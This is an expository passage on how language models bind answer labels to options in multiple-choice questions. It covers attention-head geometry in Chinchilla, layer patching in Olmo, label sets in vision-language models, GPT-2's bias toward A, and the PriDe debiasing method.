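The number prompts also differed from the others in wording and punctuation. Chinchilla's tokenizer would have turned "(1)" into a single token, so Lieberum and colleagues wrote "1:" instead. They replaced the ending "Answer: (" with "The correct number is number". The model spread its prediction over several forms of the same answer, such as the digit, the digit with a colon and the word "one", so they added up the probabilities of these forms.

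The new ending comes after the whole list, so under causal masking it cannot have affected the keys at the labels. It could have affected the queries, which the heads now computed at the word "number" instead of at a bracket. The missing brackets beside the labels could have affected the keys. A useful control, which the five altered prompts do not include, would keep the letters A to D but write them as "A:" and end the prompt with "The correct letter is letter". If Chinchilla also failed on that prompt, the numbers would not be the cause.

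Lieberum and colleagues also observed informally that the values at the numbers seemed intact, but the heads gave the numbers almost no attention. If the heads had only failed to distinguish the four numbers, they should have spread their attention over them. Attention near zero suggests that the heads no longer identified the numbers as labels. That would be a failure of the general match between the average query and the average key, which comes before any choice among the options.

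### Shorter vectors in similar directions

To see why random letters worked less well, Lieberum and colleagues compared the queries and keys from altered prompts with the key clusters from ordinary ones. For example, they compared the key at O, the third label in M, N, O, P, with the average key at C. As before, they first subtracted the overall average from every vector. They then measured two quantities, the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the vector and the centre of the cluster, and the length of the vector's projection onto that centre:

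$$\text{projection} = \lVert k_\delta \rVert \cos\theta$$

The keys usually pointed in almost the same direction as before, and the queries mostly had a cosine above 0.6. The projections were longest in ordinary prompts and those with a changed format, shorter with random letters, and shortest with numbers. Lieberum and colleagues think this length, more than direction, separates cases with high recovered loss from those with low.

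The tetrahedron example shows how much length matters. The score is a dot product, so C's lead over the other labels shrinks by the product of the two changes in length:

| Query length | Key length | Lead of C | Attention on C | Attention on each other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 4 | 95% | 2% |
| Full | Half | 2 | 71% | 10% |
| Half | Half | 1 | 48% | 17% |
| Quarter | Quarter | 0.25 | 30% | 23% |

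When both vectors are half as long, C still receives more attention than any other label. The pseudocode for these heads picks the best match, so its output would stay the same. But the real head would write a much weaker signal. If full attention to a label adds 2 to the logit of its letter, the head's contribution to C's lead over each other letter falls from about 1.9 to 0.6.

The query's direction also has some effect. A full-length query with a cosine of 0.6 to the key at C would reduce C's average lead over the other three labels from 4 to 2.4. The new labels cause only part of this reduction, because the queries in ordinary prompts are already scattered around the keys.

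Both measurements compare each vector with a fixed reference, but attention depends on how the four keys differ from one another. If a new set of labels shifted all four keys equally, their cosines and projections would change, but every label's score would change by the same amount and the head would still attend most to the same option. Lieberum and colleagues make a similar point, and consider such details important for predicting how a head would treat a mixed list such as 1, 2, C and D.

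The toy example illustrates what might happen with the labels 1, 2, C and D. Suppose the keys at 1 and 2 are a quarter of their usual length, while the query and the keys at C and D are unchanged. When the third option is right, C receives 91 per cent of the attention. When the second is right, 2 receives only 58 per cent. The head would then be reliable for the last two options but much less so for the first two. This assumes that it still attends to the numbers as labels, which it may not.

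### Why the values do not carry over

The correct-letter heads perform badly on altered labels when their values are reduced to three dimensions, probably because the values depend more on the letter than the keys do. The third label can have much the same key whether it is C or O, since its position is the same, but its value has to differ because the head must raise the logit of a different letter. Suppose that each value consists of a part common to all labels and a part specific to the letter. Three directions fitted to A, B, C and D are unlikely to capture the parts specific to M, N, O and P. Projecting the new values onto those directions would leave mostly the common part, so the head would write nearly the same thing whichever label it attended to.

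The heads may still be able to copy other labels, even though the reduced values fail. The informal observation about intact values at the numbers suggests that the full-size OV circuit may copy them quite well.

### Olmo and Qwen start with the expected letters

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested smaller models with three sets of unusual labels: Q, Z, R and X; O, E, B and P; and the numbers 1 to 4. Each prompt gave three solved examples before the question, with the same labels as the question, to show how the labels worked. Chinchilla was given no examples.

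When the labels were random letters, vocabulary projection showed that Olmo 0724 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, although none of these was a label anywhere in the prompt. Both models then switched abruptly to the printed labels, Olmo at layer 29 of 32 and Qwen at layer 23 of 28. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the same projection on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but name only Olmo and Qwen as showing the switch.

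Olmo showed no such detour with number labels, and A to D stayed negligible throughout. Replacing A to D with other labels is therefore not always enough to bring out the usual letters. Numbers are common labels in ordinary text, and the usual letters seem to compete only when the printed labels are unfamiliar.

Patching gave similar results. When both prompts used the labels A to D but had the correct option in different places, layer 24 was decisive in Olmo. When Wiegreffe and colleagues inserted activations from prompts with random letters, the model clearly favoured the new letter only from layer 29 onwards. Layer 29 was also decisive when they inserted activations from a prompt labelled A to D into one labelled 1 to 4, with the correct option in the same place. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's position and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

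In the planet question, Mercury would be the third option in both prompts, labelled C in one and 3 in the other. After layer 24, the vector at the final position would hold "third" in both runs, so patching it from the lettered run into the numbered run would change nothing, and layer 29 would still retrieve the 3. After layer 29, the vector would hold the label itself, so the same patch would change the answer to C.

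If the layer-24 head had copied the letter from the end of the option, as on the carry-forward route, a patch just after that layer should already have produced C. The result is therefore good evidence that Olmo stores the option's position first and fetches the symbol later, as on the lookup route. However, later heads might restore the printed label even if the patch had produced C. The heads in layer 29 might also fetch the symbol from the end of the option instead of the label, and Wiegreffe and colleagues do not report where those heads attend.

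An experiment that changed both the answer's position and the labels would remove the first reservation. Suppose the inserted activation comes from a prompt labelled A to D with Mercury first, and the receiving prompt is labelled Q, Z, R and X with Mercury third. After a patch between layers 24 and 28, Olmo would answer Q if the activation stored a position, A if it stored a letter, and R if the patch had no effect.

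The letters A to D may appear briefly because Olmo converts "third" into "C" by a learned association before it uses the list. Or the prompt may resemble a quiz, making all four usual letters more likely. If the first explanation is right, C should lead A, B and D when the third option is correct. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the rise of the four letters together and do not address this.

If C does lead, Olmo uses both the association and the lookup. The position experiments on Gemma, Llama and Qwen could not distinguish these two methods. With the usual labels, both give the same answer, so nobody would notice the second.

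The correction comes late in Olmo, which has only two layers left after layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest this could explain why some models struggle with unusual formats. Their projections cover only questions the model answered correctly, so they cannot show whether the correction comes too late, or fails, when the model answers incorrectly.

### How far the symbols matter in other models

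In Wong and colleagues' plots, shuffling the labels A to D changed the label vectors much more in Qwen3-8B than in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Models therefore seem to differ in how closely they tie a label's position to its letter. An attention head that derives its keys from these vectors could recognise the third label in Llama whatever its letter, but in Qwen the key for the third label would change with the letter.

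That inference is tentative because the plots show only the two directions of greatest variance in the residual stream, and a head might read others. Shuffling the usual letters is also a different test from using random capitals, because a C in the wrong place could mislead a model, while random capitals may include none of the usual letters.

Heads that attend to the end of an option may depend less on the label symbols, because the query can match the key at the newline without any information about the label. *Listening to the Wise Few* describes its select-and-copy heads as invariant to label symbols, and its synthetic task has versions with other labels and other numbers of options.

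However, the QK-score measures only how well the head selects the right option. The head must also pass on something that identifies the new label, so it could have a high QK-score with the labels O, E, B and P while the model still outputs the wrong letter. In Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence suggests that L17 H24 carries the letter itself, so its OV circuit would need to transmit O as well as it transmits C. A head that passes on only the option's position would not have this problem, but a later head would need to look up the label.

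### Attention margins in a vision-language model

*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* provides the most systematic comparison of label sets, using questions about images. The study changed only the labels and kept the punctuation around them fixed. It selected four copy heads using V\*Bench, a set of questions about details in high-resolution images, then used the same heads on A-OKVQA, which requires general knowledge. The table below gives the attention margins of these heads, measured here as the gap between the two labels that received the most attention.

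| Labels | Margin, V\*Bench | Accuracy, V\*Bench | Margin, A-OKVQA | Accuracy, A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.651 | 80.1% | 0.609 | 87.5% |
| A, B, C, D | 0.648 | 79.6% | 0.596 | 87.6% |
| Names of Greek letters | 0.620 | 76.7% | – | – |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.543 | 75.5% | 0.526 | 85.7% |
| I, II, III, IV | 0.499 | 74.3% | 0.509 | 86.2% |

Label sets with larger margins tended to have higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.93 on each question set. This resembles the explanation for Chinchilla, in which shorter queries and keys reduce the lead in the scores and make attention less concentrated. But the study reports only the margins, so the difference could also come from the directions of the vectors.

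The correlation of 0.93 is weaker evidence than it sounds because it rests on only five label sets in one case and four in the other. With four points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 7 per cent of the time. Accuracy on A-OKVQA also varies by less than two percentage points. There was no intervention, so the direction of cause is unclear. Greater uncertainty about which option is right would reduce both the margin and the accuracy, even if the model's copy heads handled every label equally well.

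The study also tests whether training explains the differences, since lists labelled A to D are far more common in training data than lists with unusual labels. It gave Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL three sets of single-token labels that would rarely have appeared in multiple-choice questions: Greek letter names, directions and ordinary nouns. The study reports that the Greek names did about as well as ordinary letters and better than numbers or Roman numerals, and concludes that exposure in training cannot be the only reason for the differences.

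The figures for the copy heads support this less clearly. Accuracy with Greek names was 2.9 points lower than with capital letters and only 1.2 points higher than with numbers. Greek letters also have a familiar order, so a model that has learned the sequence alpha, beta, gamma may count them much as it counts A, B, C. The nouns and directions are a better test of whether a model can work with labels that have no usual order.

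Tokenization can spoil these comparisons, as it nearly did with "(1)" in Chinchilla. Some tokenizers merge an opening bracket with the letter after it, so the plain token for the letter never appears in the list. In the formats where this happened, average accuracy fell by 43.4 per cent in LLaVA-1.5, 30.6 per cent in LLaVA-OV and 18.3 per cent in Qwen2-VL. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better in such formats, and Gemma-3's tokenizer never merges the two. A head that copies the token at the label would copy the merged token, which is not the answer the experimenter expects. A fall in accuracy after the labels change is therefore poor evidence about list positions unless each label remains a separate token.

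The format also affects the accuracy of large commercial models, though less strongly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6 and 71.8 per cent on V\*Bench across 48 combinations of labels and punctuation. Nobody outside the company can examine its attention heads, so the cause remains unknown.

### Rare labels, mixed features or other heads

Lieberum and colleagues offer two explanations for their results with random capitals. Chinchilla may have a feature for the Nth item in a list that works best with A, B, C and D because lists with those labels were so common in its training data. Alternatively, the heads may partly use the identity of the letter.

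A small calculation shows why the geometry cannot decide between them. Let $u_1$ to $u_4$ be the corners of the tetrahedron, and suppose that the key at a label is a sum of two parts:

$$k = \alpha\, u_{\text{place}} + \beta\, u_{\text{letter}}$$

The letter part is $u_1$ for A, $u_2$ for B and so on, and zero for any letter after D. In an ordinary list, the third label has the key $(\alpha + \beta)\,u_3$. If the label is O instead of C, the key is $\alpha\, u_3$. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the key for O points in the same direction as the key for C and is half as long. A single position feature that the model represents half as strongly for rare labels would produce the same key.

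Swapping two of the usual letters would distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the labels run C, B, A, D and the query specifies the third place. If the keys encode only the place, the third label still receives 95 per cent of the attention, since all four letters are familiar as labels. If the keys are an equal mixture of place and letter, A in third place and C in first place both score 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1, and the head would give each of them 44 per cent. Wong and colleagues used shuffled labels like these but did not measure the attention of individual heads.

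Results from other models fit a mixture of the two explanations somewhat better. If Qwen3-8B's label vectors encoded only position, shuffling the letters should have made little difference. Rarity alone does not explain why Chinchilla had the most trouble with numbers, which are common in lists, but this is weak evidence because the prompt also changed. Olmo, however, treated numbers and random capitals differently, as expected if familiarity mattered. Both explanations can be true, and their relative importance probably varies by model.

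Other heads might also take over when the labels change, which could account for the part of the loss that the correct-letter heads in Chinchilla do not recover. The vision-language study does not rule this out. Its four heads ranked highly with every label set, but it selected them for that property, so it would have excluded a head that worked only with numbers.

In Olmo, layer 29 becomes decisive when the labels change, but it also helps to raise the right letter when they are A to D. The late layers may be doing the same job in both cases, but the effect is visible only when the printed label differs from the expected one. To test whether the model uses different heads, an experimenter could repeat the original search for direct effects on prompts labeled with random capitals, using the logits of the four printed labels. If L40 H62 were still near the top of the list, the same heads would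 be finding the label with a weaker signal, whereas a list of different heads would mean that the model has a second way of finding it.

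## Models that know the answer but give the wrong letter

Unusual labels can cause wrong letters, but some models also fail with the ordinary labels A to D, even on questions that they can answer in another form.

### Chinchilla at three sizes

Lieberum and colleagues compared Chinchilla models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters on MMLU, giving five solved examples before each question. They scored each model twice, once by the label of the correct answer and once by its text. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

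| Parameters | Scored by label | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model scores barely above chance when it has to give a letter, but seven points above chance when it is scored on the answer texts. Lieberum and colleagues infer that it has some of the relevant knowledge but cannot match the texts to their letters. The word-matching task supports this, because only the 70B model did better than chance even though the task requires no knowledge.

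The knowledge that the 7B model fails to express is modest, however. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest:

$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

A score of 32 per cent then means the model knows about 9 per cent of the answers. Perfect symbol binding would have raised its label score by only about six points, and most of the gap between it and the 70B model comes from missing knowledge. Scoring by text also measures knowledge imperfectly, since the 70B model scored three points lower by text than by label.

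Lieberum and colleagues think symbol binding probably appeared only at 70 billion parameters because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard. Chinchilla dates from 2022, and much smaller models from 2024 support this view. Llama 3.2 3B answered every question correctly in a similar word-matching task, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B does well above chance on the colour questions. The comparison isn't controlled, because these models differ from Chinchilla in more than their training data, but it does show that symbol binding doesn't require a very large model.

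### When the skill appears in training

Wiegreffe and colleagues tracked the skill in copies of Olmo 0724 7B saved during training. On the colour questions, with three solved examples, accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100 per cent between steps 80,000 and 100,000. The last copy comes from about step 652,000, so the model learned to handle the format in the first sixth of its training. At step 100,000 it was still poor at harder question sets, so a low MMLU score at that point is weak evidence about its symbol binding.

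Such a jump in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanism appeared suddenly. Suppose that the logit of each letter $i$ is the sum of a lead $s$, which only the right letter receives, and a fixed preference $b_i$:

$$z_i = s\,[\,i \text{ is right}\,] + b_i$$

Suppose a model adds 0.8 to the logit of A on every question, whether or not A is correct, and has no bias toward the other letters. If it also adds 0.7 to the logit of the correct letter, it answers A every time and scores 25 per cent when each letter is correct equally often, as in Wiegreffe and colleagues' test. If it adds 0.9 instead, it scores 100 per cent. The correct letter's boost could therefore grow slowly for a long time before accuracy changes. In real models the boost varies between questions, so accuracy would rise less abruptly. Measuring the logits in checkpoints saved at short intervals before step 80,000 would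 show whether this happened in Olmo.

The right letter's lead kept growing after the jump. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the model ranked the right letter first, but its logit was only slightly higher than the others. Only much longer training widened the gap enough for the right letter to take most of the probability.

When the correct letter has only a small lead, letter bias can change the answer. Suppose the correct letter is C and the model has the same preference of 0.8 for A. If C leads by 0.5 before that preference is added, it gets 28 per cent of the probability and A gets 38 per cent, so the model gives the wrong letter. If C leads by 4, it gets 93 per cent and A gets only 4. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that narrow leads may also explain why small edits to a network can reduce its letter bias, as Li and Gao found in *Anchored Answers* (2024).

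### GPT-2's preference for A

Li and Gao studied GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models from 2019 with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They tested four sizes on five sets of questions and kept only questions whose right answer was not A. GPT-2 Large still answered A to at least 97.6 per cent of the questions in every set, and GPT-2 Medium to at least 81.5 per cent. The smallest model was less biased towards A. The largest, GPT-2 XL, answered A to 98 per cent of questions that asked for a later year but to only 17 per cent of the logic puzzles.

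Two of the sets were adapted from tasks that GPT-2 does well in ordinary text. In one, the model has to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. When Li and Gao turned these sentences into questions with two options, GPT-2 Large chose A, the wrong name, every time. The preference for A persisted when the options were random characters or random words, especially in the two largest models, so it does not depend on the options' content.

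Li and Gao traced much of the preference for A to individual neurons in the MLPs. They call the fixed vector that a neuron writes its *value vector* (unrelated to the values of an attention head). They first looked for MLP layers that raised the logit of A above the logit of the right letter at the final position. These layers were late in the network, for example layer 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small and layer 34 of 36 in GPT-2 Large, counting from zero. In each of these layers, they took the ten neurons with the largest outputs and kept those that favoured A by more than 4 logits.

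Many of the value vectors favour "A", "a" and "An" when projected onto the vocabulary. One in GPT-2 Small favours "The", "This", "A", "There" and "It". These words often begin English sentences, and a sentence could reasonably follow "Answer:". Part of the preference for A may therefore come from its use as an English word and have nothing to do with lists. Another vector, in GPT-2 Medium, favours "first", "1" and "begin", which looks more like a preference for the first option. Li and Gao did not test these interpretations separately.

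Some attention heads also contribute to these errors. In the example that Li and Gao show from GPT-2 Small, two heads attended from the final colon more to the label A than to the right label. Li and Gao tried to correct such heads by swapping the attention on the two labels. For one head in GPT-2 Medium, the swap corrected more than 90 per cent of the answers on the sentences about two people, but fewer than 30 per cent in each of the other sets. For the heads they tried in the largest model, it corrected very few. They conclude that the MLPs contribute more than the attention heads.

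Their main intervention edits a single value vector $v$:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - W_U[\text{A}] + 8\, W_U[\text{right letter}]$$

Here $W_U[\cdot]$ is a letter's row in the unembedding matrix. After the edit, accuracy was often close to 100 per cent on questions the model had previously answered with A.

GPT-2 Small scored 100 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, after Li and Gao edited one vector. This is weak evidence that the edit restored symbol binding, because the edit's last term adds the direction of the right letter. It is hard to believe that so small a model knew all those answers and failed to give them only because it preferred A. The result also depends heavily on how much of the right letter's direction the edit adds. For another neuron in the same model, accuracy on the sentences about two people fell from 44.6 to 1.2 per cent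 when Li and Gao reduced the factor multiplying that direction from 8 to 5.

The edits show that a single neuron can determine the letter. Subtracting the direction of A without adding anything would better test whether the preference was hiding a correct choice.

### A preference for a letter or for a place

When the labels are in their usual order, a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first option. If the model adds $b_i$ for the letter and $p_i$ for the position, an experimenter can measure only their sum. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*.

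They first measured the size of the combined effect. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, without solved examples, when the right answer is in its original position and when it is moved to the same position in every question.

| Model | Original | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon Instruct 40B | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
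| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Llama 30B scored 27 points higher when the correct answer was always A than when it was always D, while Falcon Instruct 40B scored 31 points lower. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern within model families, even among models of different sizes trained on the same data, so the frequency of each letter in that data cannot fully explain these differences.

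To summarise the bias in one number, they used the recall of each letter, which is the share of questions with that right letter that the model answers correctly. Their measure is the standard deviation of the recalls:

$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R_i - \bar R\big)^2}$$

If a model's recalls for A, B, C and D are 80, 60, 60 and 40 per cent, their mean is 60 per cent and their standard deviation (RStd) is about 14 percentage points. A model with no preference for any letter would have an RStd near zero, however many questions it got wrong.

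Zheng and colleagues then changed the prompts in two ways. First, they shuffled the labels so that B could appear beside any option, which should stop a preference for a position from making the recalls of the letters differ. Second, they removed the labels and had the model select an answer text, which leaves only a preference for a position. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, RStd was 5.5 with ordinary labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 without labels. Across all 20 models, removing the labels reduced RStd by 6.4 points on average. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the preference is mainly for letters.

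The effect of removing the labels varied widely between models. RStd barely fell in Falcon 40B (from 6.7 to 6.1) and rose in Llama 2 13B (from 7.5 to 9.6), where the preferences for certain letters and certain positions may partly cancel each other when the labels are present. Removing the labels also changes the task. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues compared the likelihoods of the answer texts, adjusted for length, so the model never had to look up a label. A correct-letter head whose query favours the first item would create a position preference only when the prompt has labels, so the test without labels would not detect it.

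*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) disputes the other half of the argument. It repeated the shuffling experiment and could not rule out a preference for positions, because the change in RStd varied so widely between models. It then replaced A to D with rare symbols that have no natural order and shuffled those. The models were still biased, and the bias changed unpredictably, so a preference for familiar letters cannot explain all of the bias.

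*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on a set of questions about teaching, with the right answer moved to each of the four positions. Some of the models avoided D, whereas earlier work had stressed a preference for A. This design cannot separate the effect of the letter from the effect of its position either. The average accuracy over the four versions was very close to the accuracy on the original questions, whose right answers were spread about evenly over the letters. A balanced test can therefore give a stable overall score even when a model's chance of answering a given question correctly depends on the right answer's position.

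### Removing the preference from the output

PriDe, the correction that Zheng and colleagues propose, doesn't need to know whether a preference is for letters or for places. It treats the model's output as the product of a prior for the label and a belief about the text beside it:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{label } i) \;\propto\; P_{\text{prior}}(\text{label } i) \times P_{\text{belief}}(\text{text beside label } i)$$

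The model's prior preference for each label can be estimated by rotating the answer texts while leaving the labels in place, so that each text appears once beside each label. The logarithms of the observed probabilities are then averaged for each label. The texts add the same amount to every label's average, so any remaining difference between the labels must come from the prior.

Suppose a question has two options, and the model favours the letter A by 0.8 and the correct answer, "Mercury", by 0.5. With Mercury beside A, A's logit is 1.3 higher than B's. With Mercury beside B, A's logit is still 0.3 higher, so the model gives the wrong letter. The average of the two gaps is 0.8, which is the preference for A. Subtracting it from the second gap leaves −0.5, so the corrected answer is B.

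The method doesn't need to know the correct answers. Zheng and colleagues estimated the prior on 5 per cent of the questions and applied it to the rest, which takes only 15 per cent more computation when there are four options. They compared it with a method that needs more computation because it rotates the options in every question and averages the probability each option's text receives. The table gives the average change in accuracy over the 20 models, in percentage points, with no solved examples in the prompt.

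| Question set | PriDe | Rotating every question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +1.2 | +4.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | +1.3 | +5.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | +1.7 | +7.9 |

The gains were much larger in some models. Llama 2 7B answered 31.9 per cent of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly on its own, 41.5 per cent with PriDe and 56.0 per cent with full rotation. It evidently had far more information about the right answers than its chosen letters showed. Scoring the answer texts without labels gave only 32.2 per cent, so that method would not have revealed this.

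PriDe also makes some correct answers wrong. In Llama 30B it changed 11.8 per cent of the answers on MMLU. Of these, 31 per cent went from wrong to right, 25 per cent from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong letter to another. The models usually had low confidence in the answers that changed, and the new answer had typically been among their top two choices. One would expect this if a fixed preference matters mainly when the right letter has a narrow lead.

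Simpler remedies did little for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Telling it that the options were in random order raised its RStd on MMLU slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1, and asking it instead to reason step by step lowered RStd only to 4.5.

For the open models, all these figures come from the letter probabilities at a single position. *Look at the Text* (2024) concludes that instruction-tuned models are more robust when they write out an answer than such tests suggest. If so, some of the measured bias affects only the first token the model would produce, and a user who reads the whole answer may never encounter it.

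### Which errors the heads could explain

A correct-letter head that matches queries and keys poorly gives the right letter only a small lead. The smaller Chinchilla models may fail for this reason, but Lieberum and colleagues searched for heads only in the 70B model. The 7B model might have no correct-letter heads, or it might have some that spread their attention too evenly over the labels. The failure could also come from an earlier step, since even a working correct-letter head can't pick out the right label if there are no content gatherers to supply its query. The cause is also unclear for Olmo before step 80,000. Copies of the model from that period would make it easier to find, because researchers could track which heads change as accuracy rises.

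A model can have a fixed preference for a letter even when it matches answers to letters correctly. The neurons in GPT-2 are the best-documented source of such a preference, and Chinchilla's single-letter heads and specialised MLPs could have a similar effect if their contributions do not balance out. In Llama 3.1 8B on HellaSwag, PriDe helped about as much as reading the answer from the best select-and-copy head, which suggests that a preference added elsewhere in the model often outweighed the head's correct choice.

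The correct-letter heads may also cause a kind of error that PriDe could not repair. In Chinchilla, the directions for at least two letters overlap in each of these heads. If C and D overlap, the model should tend to answer C when D is right, and D when C is right, without confusing either with A. A fixed preference for C would instead make the model wrongly answer C whichever other letter was right. PriDe can correct only this second pattern, because it removes the same amount from C in every question. A table of chosen letters against right letters would distinguish the two patterns, but recalls do not, because they leave out which wrong letter the model chose.

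Such overlap might explain some of the difference between PriDe and full rotation, which averages over several placements of the same text. But the difference could have other causes. The preference may vary from question to question, while PriDe applies one average to them all. Causal masking may also make the model's belief about a text depend on the order of the options, contrary to PriDe's assumption. And full rotation would reduce random errors simply by averaging several answers. The measurements don't separate these effects.

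It is also unclear why models trained on the same data favour different letters, or why some of the models tested in 2025 avoid D. The heads may treat D differently because the model can judge it by elimination, but that would seem to make D easier to choose correctly.
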